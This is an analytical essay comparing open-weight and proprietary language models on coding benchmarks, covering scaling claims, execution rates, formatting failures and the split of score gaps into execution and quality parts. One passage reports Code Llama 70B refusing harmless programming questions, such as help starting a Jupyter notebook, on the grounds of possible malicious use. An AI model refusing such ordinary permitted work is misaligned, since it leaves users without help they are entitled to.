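Qwen's chat models gained 5.4 points per doubling in size from 1.8B to 7B, 6.1 from 7B to 14B, and 4.0 from 14B to 72B. The last rate is about a third lower than the one before it, a much smaller drop than eight-ninths. The test included no Qwen model between 14B and 72B, so a bend in that range is possible, but these figures give little reason to expect one.

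Of these families, only Code Llama has a model just below 40B and another above it. It is also the only large model in the comparison that specialises in code, so the claim depends heavily on it. Li and colleagues found that for 58 of the 234 questions, all of the 58 harmless, at least one of its ten answers included an apology and a refusal. One user couldn't start a Jupyter notebook, a tool for running code in small pieces, and the model declined to help on the grounds that someone might use the software maliciously.

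Li and colleagues blame excessive safety training, but their examples suggest another cause. In all three, the model gives a relevant answer, prints the internal markers that separate turns in a conversation, and then apologises as if replying to a new message. Most chat models are designed for input in a particular format, and the paper's list of formats has none for Code Llama. According to the paper, models missing from the list received plain text, so the 70B model may have failed to stop where it should have.

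It is unclear how many points were lost this way, because an answer that contains the right keywords earns credit even if an apology follows. The base version of Code Llama, which had no chat training to make it cautious, also fell on InfiBench, from 47.4% at 34B to 40.6% at 70B, but it improved on HumanEval, from 48.8% to 53.0%. Something went wrong with Code Llama 70B on InfiBench in particular, and one model's poor result is weak evidence for a general limit.

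DeepSeek Coder V2 doesn't settle what happens beyond 40B either, because Li and colleagues count its size in two ways. They treat it as a 236B model when they say that its score of 65.5% falls within the range they predicted from their lines. In an appendix, they leave it out of the comparison of large models because it uses only 21B parameters at a time. If 21B is the right figure, it beat Codestral at about the same size, and its score is not evidence about models above 40B.

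Newer models scored much higher than older ones of the same size, which is hard to reconcile with a barrier at 40B. Llama 3 70B scored 13 points more than Llama 2 70B, and Qwen2 72B scored five more than the first Qwen 72B. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in December 2026, has 75 times as many parameters as the supposed limit. It has no InfiBench score, but its maker evidently found the extra size useful. The 40B claim is best read as describing the models that companies had released by mid-2024, when the strongest code models happened to be medium-sized.

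### Phi-2 and the danger of a single test

Microsoft's early Phi models, which relied on better training data to make up for their small size, did well on HumanEval but badly on InfiBench. Phi-2 solved 48.2% of the HumanEval problems but scored 16.7% on InfiBench, while the base version of Llama 2 70B solved 28.7% of the HumanEval problems and scored 37.7% on InfiBench. Someone choosing between these two models for a programming assistant would have picked a different one depending on which test they used.

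The InfiBench paper lists Phi-2 with 1.3B parameters and Phi-1 with 2.7B. These sizes appear to be swapped, since the *Phi-3 Technical Report* gives 2.7B for Phi-2.

Li and colleagues suspect that the makers of some small models optimised them for HumanEval-style exercises at the expense of other skills. That is plausible for Phi-2, but it isn't the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also list the Phi models they tested as lacking instruction tuning, and such models usually did badly on InfiBench. Scores on the two tests mostly agreed across the 66 models that had both (a correlation of 0.81), and the largest disagreements were among small models.

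### Phi-3 against GPT-3.5

Phi-3 did get chat training. Microsoft compared it with GPT-3.5, not GPT-4, and ran every model through the same internal software.

| Test | Subject | Phi-3 3.8B | Phi-3 7B | Phi-3 14B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | short Python problems | 58.5 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| MBPP | short Python problems | 70.0 | 71.7 | 75.2 | 77.8 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 82.5 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
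| BIG-Bench Hard | reasoning | 71.7 | 79.1 | 81.4 | 68.3 |
| TriviaQA | factual recall | 64.0 | 58.1 | 73.9 | 85.8 |

The 14B model roughly matched GPT-3.5 on coding, and even the 3.8B model was within eight points. All three sizes beat GPT-3.5 on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard but scored 12 to 28 points below it on factual recall.

Microsoft's explanation is that a small model lacks the capacity to store many facts. That must be partly true, but it doesn't fit the table well, because the 7B Phi-3 model recalled less than the 3.8B one. Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, scored 75.2 on the same test, higher than the Phi-3 model with twice as many parameters. Phi-3's training data is probably much of the reason, since Microsoft deliberately removed facts from it to make room for reasoning.

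Scores can also level off well below 40B parameters. Some of Phi-3's scores improved much less between 7B and 14B than between 3.8B and 7B. Microsoft's researchers suspected that the training data mix, which they had tuned for smaller models, didn't suit the 14B model. A similar explanation could apply equally well to the large models on InfiBench.

A later version of the report adds Phi-3.5 and some newer rivals. Phi-3.5-MoE, which has 42B parameters and uses 6.6B at a time, scored 70.7 on HumanEval, against 86.6 for GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-4o. It did better on RepoQA, which tests whether a model can understand long stretches of code, averaging 85 over five programming languages, against 90.6 for GPT-4o.

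### Phi-4 against GPT-4o

By the end of 2024, a 14B open-weight model could beat GPT-4o at some kinds of reasoning. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) compares the model, Phi-4, with GPT-4o and with Llama 3.3 70B, which has five times as many parameters.

| Test | Subject | Phi-4 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 56.1 | 49.1 | 50.6 |
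| MATH | competition mathematics | 80.4 | 66.3 | 74.6 |
| HumanEval | short Python problems | 82.6 | 78.9 | 90.6 |
| PhiBench | Microsoft's own mixed test | 56.2 | 57.1 | 72.4 |
| IFEval | following exact instructions | 63.0 | 89.3 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA | factual recall | 3.0 | 20.9 | 39.4 |

Phi-4's lead over Llama 3.3 is uncertain. Abdin and colleagues think the strict answer format in their test may have lowered Llama's scores. Meta reports 77 on MATH and 88 on HumanEval for Llama 3.3, and the HumanEval figure would put it ahead of Phi-4.

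PhiBench may be the most informative row for technical questions. Its coding tasks include debugging, finishing incomplete programs and explaining code, and Microsoft's researchers wrote the questions so that none would appear in the training data. GPT-4o scored 16 points higher than Phi-4, even though the researchers also used the test to guide Phi-4's development, which should favour Phi-4 if anything.

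Phi-4's SimpleQA score of 3.0 is low partly because Abdin and colleagues trained it to decline questions it would probably get wrong, which the scoring method doesn't reward. Before that training, the base model scored higher than a Qwen model of the same size, which got 5.4. The training lowered Phi-4's score by a few points at most, so it explains very little of the gap to GPT-4o.

The same team ran an experiment that helps separate the effects of data and size. They trained a 13B model entirely on synthetic data (text written by other language models) and compared it with the 14B Phi-3 before chat training. The new model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. When they replaced half of the data with rewritten web pages, the model scored 13.3 points higher than Phi-3 on HumanEval and only 7.7 points lower on TriviaQA. Two models of nearly the same size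 can therefore differ by about 15 points in factual recall because of their data alone. For Phi-4, the team included more ordinary web text than was best for reasoning, to recover some of the lost factual knowledge.

Many technical questions depend on factual recall. A model can work out how to sort a list, but it has to remember which menu contains a setting or which version of a library introduced a feature. This may be why DeepSeek Coder V2 matched GPT-4 at writing code but lagged on configurations and explanations. Giving a model a search engine helps. In one of Microsoft's examples, the smallest Phi-3 answered a question about the 2026 Winter Olympics incorrectly on its own and correctly with web search. Abdin and colleagues expect search to reduce such errors in Phi-4 but not eliminate them.

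### Small and medium-sized models in 2026

*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer set of models on a narrow but realistic debugging task. Refactoring means reorganising a program without changing what it does. Code editors can do it automatically, but they sometimes break the program. The researchers collected 226 such failures from bug reports for three popular Java editors. In 185 of them, the new program would not compile, so it could not run at all. In the other 41, it ran but behaved differently from the original.

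Each model received a short program, about eleven lines long on average, as it was before and after a change. It had to say whether the new version failed to compile, behaved differently or was fine. If it reported different behaviour, it also had to write a test that gave different results on the two versions, and the researchers ran that test to check. They ran the experiments in April 2026.

| Model | Access | All 226 bugs | Compilation errors | Behaviour changes |
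|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | open weights | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | open weights | 27.9% | 30.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | open weights | 80.5% | 77.8% | 92.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | open weights | 96.5% | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | open weights | 75.7% | 72.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | proprietary | 93.8% | 94.1% | 92.7% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | proprietary | 94.7% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
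| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | proprietary | 99.6% | 100.0% | 97.6% |

Google's Gemma 4, with 31B parameters, beat two of the three proprietary models. It also beat the slightly larger Qwen 3.6 by 21 points, so here too training mattered more than a small difference in size. The two smallest models came last, but they date from 2024, and this table doesn't show how much of their failure is due to size and how much to age.

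Some of the gap comes from the required reply format. The models had to reply in JSON, a strict notation for data, and several replies from Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 were malformed. Phi-4's low IFEval score had already shown this weakness. Gheyi and colleagues say that Llama 3.2's score of zero is not evidence about small models in general.

Gemma beat GPT-5.4 by six bugs out of 226, in a single run. GPT-5.4 scored between 93.8% and 94.7% over five runs, all below Gemma's score. However, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its default setting, which turns off extended reasoning before answering. It is also no longer OpenAI's strongest model, so the result doesn't show that a 31B model had caught up with the strongest models of December 2026.

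A more basic weakness is that every example in the task contains a bug. A program that always replied "compilation error" would score 81.9%, more than GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen 3.6, but it would be useless in practice because it would also reject every correct refactoring. Gheyi and colleagues checked for false alarms with 50 correct refactorings, but they tested only two models. GPT-OSS-20B accepted 43, and GPT-5.4, this time with some reasoning turned on, accepted 48. Gemma's rate of false alarms is unknown.

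The results on the 41 behaviour changes are more convincing, because a model could only get them right by writing a working test. A model is also most useful for finding these bugs, since a compiler already finds compilation errors. GPT-OSS-20B matched GPT-5.4 and Claude at 38 out of 41, and Gemma matched Gemini at 40.

Repeated attempts narrowed the gap between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.4, much as scoring the best of ten answers can on InfiBench. GPT-OSS-20B was 13 points behind on the first try. After five tries it was about four points behind, having solved 92.9% of the cases at least once, compared with 97.3% for GPT-5.4. But its answers were less consistent. They were all right or all wrong across the five tries on only 64% of the cases, compared with about 93% for GPT-5.4, so a programmer who asked GPT-OSS-20B once would have had less reason to trust the answer.

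Running locally, Gemma took an average of 111 seconds per case and about seven hours for the whole set, while GPT-5.4 finished in 12 minutes through OpenAI's API.

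## How often the code in an answer runs

An answer can look right even when its code doesn't work. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) compares answers from ChatGPT and Llama 2 with Stack Overflow answers by text similarity, and reports that both models come close to the human answers. One of its Llama 2 examples has a similarity score of 0.72 but contains code that fails, and researchers have to run the code to catch such cases.

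### From answer to verdict

Running the code takes up to five steps, and each has its own ways to fail.

| Step | What the researcher does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | separates the code from the explanation around it | the answer has no code, scatters it over several blocks, or loses its formatting |
| Parse or compile | checks that the code follows the rules of the language | a bracket is missing or the indentation is wrong |
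| Install | supplies the libraries that the code loads | the test machine lacks the library, has the wrong version, or the library doesn't exist |
| Run | executes the code on some input | the code calls an invented function, divides by zero or never finishes |
| Test | compares the output with the right answer | the output is wrong |

The same mistake can surface at different steps in different languages. If a program calls a function that doesn't exist, a Java compiler rejects the program before it starts. Python raises an error only when it reaches that line, so a run that never gets there finishes without one.

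Some answers fail because of how they are tested rather than because the model made a mistake. An answer may load pandas, a popular data library, and crash on a test machine that lacks it, although it would have worked on the user's computer. Others fail because they contain only the few lines that need changing, which is often what the user wanted.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count answers that contain no code when they calculate the execution rate. If half of a model's answers contain code and all of that code runs, the rate is 100% of the answers with code but 50% of all answers.

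### One set of programs, three rates

*Evaluating the Limitations of Local LLMs in Solving Complex Programming Challenges* (Matotek, Cassel and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to show how much the stopping point matters. The researchers ran eight open-weight models with 6.7B to 9B parameters on their university's server. Each model wrote one Python program for each of 3,589 problems from Kattis, a website that judges programming solutions. Kattis forbids users to share solutions, so the models had probably seen few solutions in training.

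The table covers six of the eight models. A program "ran to the end" if Kattis accepted it or rejected it only for a wrong answer. The remaining programs used too much time or memory.

| Model | Did not compile | Crashed | Ran to the end | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.9% | 32.3% | 60.5% | 5.7% |
| Yi-Coder 9B | 3.8% | 22.3% | 69.0% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 6.3% | 27.9% | 62.6% | 2.9% |
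| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 42.0% | 52.8% | 2.8% |
| Granite Code 8B | 5.2% | 15.7% | 78.3% | 0.5% |
| Code Llama 7B | 30.0% | 27.5% | 41.5% | 0.5% |

The gap in percentage points between Qwen2.5-Coder and Code Llama shrinks as the checks get stricter. When the code only has to compile, the models score 99% and 70%, a gap of 29 points. When it must also run, they score 60% and 41%, a gap of 19 points. When it must also pass the tests, they score 5.7% and 0.5%, a gap of about 5 points, but Qwen2.5-Coder solved twelve times as many problems.

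The ranking changes too. IBM's Granite Code had the highest execution rate of the eight models and one of the two lowest acceptance rates. It was also the fastest to answer, so it may have written short, simple programs with little in them that could crash. Every model's execution rate could also be slightly too high. If Kattis stops judging a program at its first failed test, some of the programs with wrong answers would have crashed on a later test.

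Matotek and colleagues conclude that the best local models had about half the acceptance rate of the proprietary ones, at 5.7% compared with 10.9% for Gemini 1.5 and 10.7% for GPT-4. But the proprietary figures come from an earlier study of 1,981 Kattis problems, and the two sets may not be equally hard. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 204 problems. If all of them were among those 1,981, its rate there would be 10.3%, almost level with GPT-4. If the earlier set was harder than the full one, the true gap is wider than reported.

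Matotek and colleagues quote the earlier study's breakdown by difficulty, which should help with this, but the figures they give don't match the totals. They list 65 accepted solutions among the easiest problems, 48 in the next group and practically none beyond that, or about 113 in all, but the totals for the two models are 217 and 211.

The local models were also compressed, which probably lowered their scores a little. Their files take up a little over half a gigabyte per billion parameters, or somewhat more than four bits per parameter. So the comparison is between proprietary models and what a small server can run. That is useful, but it doesn't measure how good the open-weight models are at full precision.

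### Answers with no usable code

On Kattis, the code at least reached the automated judge. In some older comparisons, much of the apparent gap between open-weight and proprietary models arose at the first step, getting code that could be tested.

*Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?* (Zhong and Wang, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and several other models on 1,208 Java questions from Stack Overflow. The questions covered 18 common Java functions that programmers often misuse. The prompt told the model which function to use and asked for a reply in a set format. One version of the prompt had no example, a second included an example question and answer about an unrelated function, and a third included an example that used the same function correctly.

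The table shows the share of all questions for which the model produced code that Zhong and Wang count as compilable.

| Model | Access | No example | Unrelated example | Example with the same function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | proprietary | 90.2% | 91.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | proprietary | 79.1% | 91.1% | 80.7% |
| Llama 2 | open weights | 9.0% | 80.1% | 72.9% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | open weights | 37.2% | 83.9% | 64.2% |
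| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B chat | open weights | 50.0% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

Without an example, Llama 2 trailed GPT-4 by 81 points, mainly because most of its answers contained no code. Adding one example unrelated to the question cut the gap to 11 points. The example showed Llama 2 what a reply should look like, but it can't have taught the model much Java. With the same help, the small DeepSeek Coder overtook GPT-4.

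"Compilable" is a generous term here because Zhong and Wang's software parses each fragment, after adding any surrounding code it needs, but never runs it. Code that loads a missing library or calls an invented function can pass, so the true execution rates must be lower, though these figures don't measure by how much.

The study is still valuable because it also measures one kind of quality on the same answers. The software checks each piece of code against 41 rules for using the 18 functions safely, such as closing a file after writing to it or handling the error if the file can't be opened. If *c* is the share of questions with compilable code and *m* is the share of that code that breaks a rule, the share of questions with code that passes both checks is:

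*c* × (1 − *m*)

For GPT-4 without an example, *c* is 0.902 and *m* is 0.688, which gives 28%.

| Model | No example | Unrelated example | Example with the same function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 29% | 50% |
| Llama 2 | 8% | 31% | 26% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B chat | 26% | 40% | 53% |

By this measure, Llama 2 did slightly better than GPT-4 when both were given an unrelated example. It fell behind again when the example showed how to use the function correctly, because GPT-4 followed the example and Llama 2 didn't.

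I wouldn't read this as Llama 2 matching GPT-4 on Java, because the rules don't test whether the code does what the user asked. Longer and more complete programs also have more places to break a rule. Zhong and Wang kept only questions whose Stack Overflow answer contained a misuse, so the failure rates are much higher than they would be for typical Java questions.

Formatting caused a different problem in *Can OpenSource beat ChatGPT?* (2024). Mayer, Heumann and Aßenmacher gave five chatbots 89 Python tasks from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, and submitted the code to the site's tests.

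| Chatbot | Access | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | proprietary | 52 (58%) |
| BingChat (GPT-4) | proprietary | 35 (39%) |
| Bard (PaLM 2) | proprietary | 16 (18%) |
| Code Llama Instruct 34B | open weights | 8 (9%) |
| Llama 2 chat 70B | open weights | 6 (7%) |

Code Llama's answers had no indentation. Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong to a function or a loop, so such code cannot run. Mayer and colleagues put the indentation back by hand in all 89 answers before testing them. Code Llama would probably have solved nothing if they had submitted the answers unchanged.

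The model probably did not cause the missing indentation. Mayer and colleagues used Code Llama through a hosting company's chat website. In the sample they print, the code appears as ordinary text between Code Llama's own tags, and the website may have dropped the spaces at the start of each line when displaying it. The base version of the model solved nearly half of the HumanEval problems, which it could not have done without indenting its Python.

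Even with the repair, Code Llama trailed ChatGPT by 49 points, so formatting explains little of this gap. Of the 328 failed answers across the five chatbots, the researchers report that 7 contained no code, 58 had a syntax or indentation error, 68 crashed while running, 17 ran out of time or memory, and 178 ran but gave a wrong answer. Undefined names caused 17 of the crashes, and properties or methods that an object didn't have caused 9. In Python, forgetting to import a library or inventing a function would cause these errors.

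BingChat used GPT-4 but solved fewer tasks than ChatGPT with the older GPT-3.5, so the size of the gap depends on the proprietary product tested. Matotek and colleagues cite a test on 204 LeetCode problems in which Code Llama solved 9.3% on the first attempt and GitHub Copilot, a proprietary programming assistant, solved 9.2%.

### Invented functions and datasets

LeetCode and Kattis problems rarely need anything beyond a language's standard library, so they do little to test the installation step or the use of unfamiliar libraries. In *Can large language models generate geospatial code?*, Hou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested a field where knowledge of specific libraries and platforms matters a great deal. Geospatial programs process maps and satellite images, often on platforms such as Google Earth Engine that have their own functions and dataset catalogues. A program with a wrong dataset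 address will fail even if its logic is correct.

The researchers gave 21 models 250 code-writing tasks, and experts checked whether the code ran on the platforms. Each model answered once with a direct prompt and once with a prompt asking it to reason step by step. The scores range from 0 to 1 and appear to be the share of tasks whose code ran.

| Model | Access | Direct prompt | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
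| GPT-4 | proprietary | 0.488 | 0.584 |
| Claude 3 Opus | proprietary | 0.464 | 0.580 |
| StarCoder 2 15B | open weights | 0.440 | 0.552 |
| Llama 3 70B | open weights | 0.388 | 0.488 |
| Code Llama 34B | open weights | 0.372 | 0.488 |
| Code Llama 13B | open weights | 0.360 | 0.404 |
| Code Llama 7B | open weights | 0.320 | 0.436 |

With the same prompt for both models, GPT-4 leads Code Llama 34B by 0.12 (direct) or 0.10 (step by step). Comparing GPT-4's best score, 0.584, with Code Llama 34B's direct score, 0.372, gives a gap of 0.21, about twice as large, because the two scores come from different prompts. StarCoder 2, a 15B code model, came within 0.05 of GPT-4 on either prompt.

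Asking Code Llama to reason step by step helped more than using a larger version of the model. Step-by-step prompting raised the 7B model's score by 0.12, while going from 7B to 34B raised the direct score by 0.05.

Hou and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models' lack of knowledge about the platforms, and their other tests support this. On questions about the platforms' functions, GPT-4 got 74% right and Code Llama 34B got 60%. On questions about the built-in datasets, GPT-4 got 43%, and Code Llama's 25% was no better than guessing. If a model hasn't learned a dataset's address, its code will contain an invented one that looks as plausible as a real one.

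GPT-4 also judged whether the code in these answers used the right data, area and time period, and five experts rated the code's readability without knowing which model had written it. These are the scores for the direct prompt.

| Model | Code runs | Right data, area and period | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.488 | 0.556 | 0.956 |
| Code Llama 34B | 0.372 | 0.300 | 0.720 |
| Code Llama 13B | 0.360 | 0.432 | 0.740 |
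| Code Llama 7B | 0.320 | 0.248 | 0.752 |

GPT-4 led Code Llama 34B by 0.12 on running code and by about twice as much on both quality measures. The gap in execution is therefore not always larger than the gap in quality, though the scales differ and the factor of two is only rough. GPT-4 may also have favoured its own answers on one quality measure, but people rated the other, readability. GPT-4's code was nearly always easy to read, but more than half of it failed to run, so its readability was a poor guide to whether it worked.

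### DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 on LeetCode

By 2025, the strongest open-weight models had closed the gap on this kind of exercise. In *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation*, Zhang and Kothari (2025) tested six models on 944 LeetCode problems in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript and Go, giving each model one attempt per problem in each language. The table shows the results averaged over the five languages.

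| Model | Access | Passed | Did not compile | Crashed | Too slow | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | open weights | 87.9% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | proprietary | 85.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | open weights | 83.9% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 10.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | proprietary | 83.1% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | open weights | 71.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 3.8% | 19.2% |
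| Llama 3.3 70B | open weights | 52.8% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 8.9% | 32.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 came first in all five languages, but it had a large advantage because it reasons at length before answering. It produced 36.5 million tokens over the whole test, against 4.7 million for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, is probably the closer comparison with GPT-4.1, and it finished slightly behind.

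Almost all the code ran. Even for Llama 3.3, which ranked last, the code failed to compile or crashed in fewer than 6% of cases. Llama 3.3 trailed GPT-4.1 by 32.5 points, and compile errors and crashes account for less than 5 of those points. Wrong output accounts for most of the rest. Measuring only whether the code ran would have made these six models look nearly equal.

Zhang and Kothari gave each model the opening lines that LeetCode expects, told it to complete them and asked for executable code with no explanation. This prompt helped by removing most of the difficulty of extracting the code from the answer, but people don't usually talk to a chatbot this way.

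No model had a compile error in Python or JavaScript on LeetCode. Zhang and Kothari suggest this is because these languages have simpler syntax and more training data. I think the way LeetCode labels errors is a more likely explanation. Python and JavaScript have no separate compilation stage for the programmer to run, so LeetCode may record their syntax errors as crashes. Kattis evidently labels them differently, since Code Llama's Python programs had 1,077 compile errors there. Adding compile errors and crashes together avoids this problem when comparing the two sites.

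Go code failed to compile most often. The failure rate was about 7% for both Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.3, and about 2% for GPT-4.1. Go's compiler is unusually strict and rejects a program just for loading a library it doesn't use.

### Why compile errors dominated a 2026 test

*Beyond Pass Rate* (Arefin, 2026), a later study, reports much worse results for open-weight models. It tested nine of them on 2,707 LeetCode problems in 12 programming languages. The best, Yi-Coder 9B, averaged 23.6% correctness, followed by Qwen2.5-Coder 14B with 22.2%. Phi-4 scored 10.3%. Compile errors made up 63% of all failures, or about 56% of all attempts.

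The models are part of the reason. They have between 3B and 27B parameters, and all nine date from 2024, so the results do not cover the open-weight models people were downloading when the study appeared in June 2026. Arefin included no proprietary models. The study reports a human acceptance rate of 57%, but this is a poor substitute for a proprietary baseline. Hou and Ji (2024), in *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code*, point out that LeetCode's acceptance rates cover all past submissions, many of which may be copies of published solutions.

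But age and size don't seem enough to explain so many compile errors. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B passed 72% of Zhang and Kothari's problems, and it would be surprising if the 14B version were really 50 points worse on the same website. The evidence is even clearer for Yi-Coder, because compile errors were its most common failure in Arefin's test, as they were for every model, but only 3.8% of its Python programs failed to compile on Kattis.

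Some of the difference must come from the languages, since Arefin's twelve include Swift, Scala and C#, where a small error can stop compilation. The handling of the answers may matter as much. LeetCode calls a function with a particular name and particular inputs, and a program in a strict language won't compile if either is wrong. Zhang and Kothari supplied the lines of code that specify both. Arefin describes prompts that asked for a "LeetCode-compatible solution" but doesn't mention such a template. A script then extracted the code block from each reply, which would lose any code outside the block.

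The data may have other problems. The study counts 325,343 attempts, but 2,707 problems, 12 languages and 9 models allow at most 292,356 combinations, so some combinations must appear more than once. Almost all the wrong answers passed none of the site's test cases, which Arefin attributes to limits in the stored records.

Arefin also scored how tidy the code was, using measures such as complexity and function length. Stable Code 3B came first on tidiness and last on correctness, with 0.7%. Very short, simple functions score well on these measures whether or not they solve the problem.

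Arefin kept the full replies as well as the extracted code. Anyone with access to them could sample the code that failed to compile, add the lines LeetCode expects and resubmit it. If most of it then compiled, the 63% would largely reflect the test set-up.

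## When the code runs but the answer is wrong

A model can lose points because its code crashes or because the code runs but does the wrong thing. The second failure is often worse for the user, because a crash produces an error message while a wrong result may go unnoticed. If a test gives crashed programs zero, we can easily calculate how much each kind of failure contributes to the gap between two models.

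### Splitting a gap into two parts

Suppose a model gives *N* answers and *R* of them run. If the others score zero, the total score divided by *N* is the same as *R*/*N* times the total score divided by *R*. In other words:

*S* = *E* × *Q*

The mean score over all answers (*S*) is the execution rate (*E*) multiplied by the mean score of the answers that ran (*Q*). A model whose code runs 80% of the time and earns 50% of the points when it runs will score 40% overall. The calculation for Zhong and Wang's Java questions was the same, except that it used code that parses instead of code that runs.

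For two models, A and B, the gap is:

*S*ᴬ − *S*ᴮ = (*E*ᴬ − *E*ᴮ) × *Q*ᴮ + *E*ᴬ × (*Q*ᴬ − *Q*ᴮ)

The first term, the execution part, is what model B would gain if its code ran as often as model A's and the extra programs were as good as the ones that already ran. The second term, the quality part, comes from differences between programs that run.

There is another way to do the split, which values the extra programs at A's mean score:

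*S*ᴬ − *S*ᴮ = (*E*ᴬ − *E*ᴮ) × *Q*ᴬ + *E*ᴮ × (*Q*ᴬ − *Q*ᴮ)

Both versions add up to the same gap, and neither is more correct. If their results differ widely, the data don't support a precise split.

### GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 in Blender

*ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures needed for this calculation for recent models. The models wrote Python programs for Blender, a 3D graphics package. Each program had to build a machine whose moving parts push each other, such as a ball that rolls down a ramp and knocks over dominoes.

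Two of the benchmark's four tasks give the model pictures of the machine, one gives it a list of parts, and the last gives it only a written specification of what has to happen. In one specification, two objects must cross the same area. The second sets off before the first enters the area, and the model has to choose a mechanism that holds the second back until the first has passed through.

For this last task, a model judge looked at frames from the finished animation and marked each condition in the specification as met or not. A program's score is the share of conditions it met. The models first answered through their APIs in a single turn, without running any code. GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, then repaired the programs that had crashed. It was told to fix technical errors and leave the intended scene alone.

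| | GPT-6 Astra (proprietary) | Kimi K3 (open weights) |
|---|---|---|
| **First attempt** | | |
| Programs that ran | 24 of 60 (40.0%) | 2 of 60 (3.3%) |
| Conditions met, all programs | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Conditions met, programs that ran | 47.9% | 45.9% |
| **After repair** | | |
| Programs that ran | 55 of 60 (91.7%) | 49 of 60 (81.7%) |
| Conditions met, all programs | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Conditions met, programs that ran | 44.8% | 22.2% |

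After repair, the execution part of the gap is 2.2 points using Kimi's mean, (0.917 − 0.817) × 22.2, and 4.5 points using Astra's mean. The same calculation for the first attempts gives a very different result.

| | Gap | Execution part | Quality part |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 17.6 points | 16.8 to 17.6 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| After repair | 22.9 points | 2.2 to 4.5 | 18.5 to 20.7 |

Kimi K3's first-attempt average of 45.9% comes from only two programs, too few to show that it builds machines about as well as Astra and just needs help with Blender's commands. Once 47 more of its programs ran after repair, the average fell by more than half. If the original two kept their scores, the 47 repaired programs averaged about 21%, compared with about 42% for the 31 that Astra gained through repair.

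This is a selection effect, because the programs that run on the first attempt are not a random sample of a model's work. A short program for an easy task has fewer lines that can crash, so a model whose programs often crash may be scored mostly on its easiest tasks. With only two programs, luck could also explain Kimi's high first figure. The bias doesn't always make the weaker model look better. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, went from 8.6% on six programs to 17.6% on eighteen.

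Comparing two models only on tasks where both programs ran would remove much of this problem, but it would leave at most two tasks here, so repairing the crashed programs was the better option.

The second ExeWorldBench task, copying a machine with 4 to 13 stages, shows that code can run and still do little of what the task requires. After repair, 79% of Kimi K3's programs ran, but their average score for making each stage trigger the next was 0.00 out of 10, compared with 2.71 for Astra's. Getting the rest of Kimi's programs to run would probably not have raised its score.

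### Open and closed models that scored alike

When called through an API, Astra was the best proprietary model on the written specifications, and Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model. The other models complicate the comparison.

| Model | Access | Ran at first | Ran after repair | Conditions met after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | proprietary | 40.0% | 91.7% | 41.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | proprietary | 73.3% | 78.3% | 31.3% |
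| Kimi K3 | open weights | 3.3% | 81.7% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | open weights | 10.0% | 81.7% | 7.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | proprietary | 1.7% | 70.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | open weights | 0.0% | 81.7% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | open weights | 10.0% | 30.0% | 5.3% |

Peng and colleagues don't group the models by access, so the access column needed checking model by model. Moonshot AI lets anyone download and modify Kimi K3, although larger companies that sell access to it need a separate agreement. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has the permissive MIT licence, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. TechNode reports that the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. eWeek reported in August 2026 that Alibaba had released weights for the Max version of Qwen3.8 under a custom licence.

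Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, is the exception. ByteDance's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026) describes access through the company's own services and mentions no downloadable weights, so the model belongs with the proprietary ones. However, it scores the same as DeepSeek and well below Kimi. Keeping a model's weights private evidently doesn't improve the Blender programs it writes, and the gap in this test is better described as one between two American companies and everyone else.

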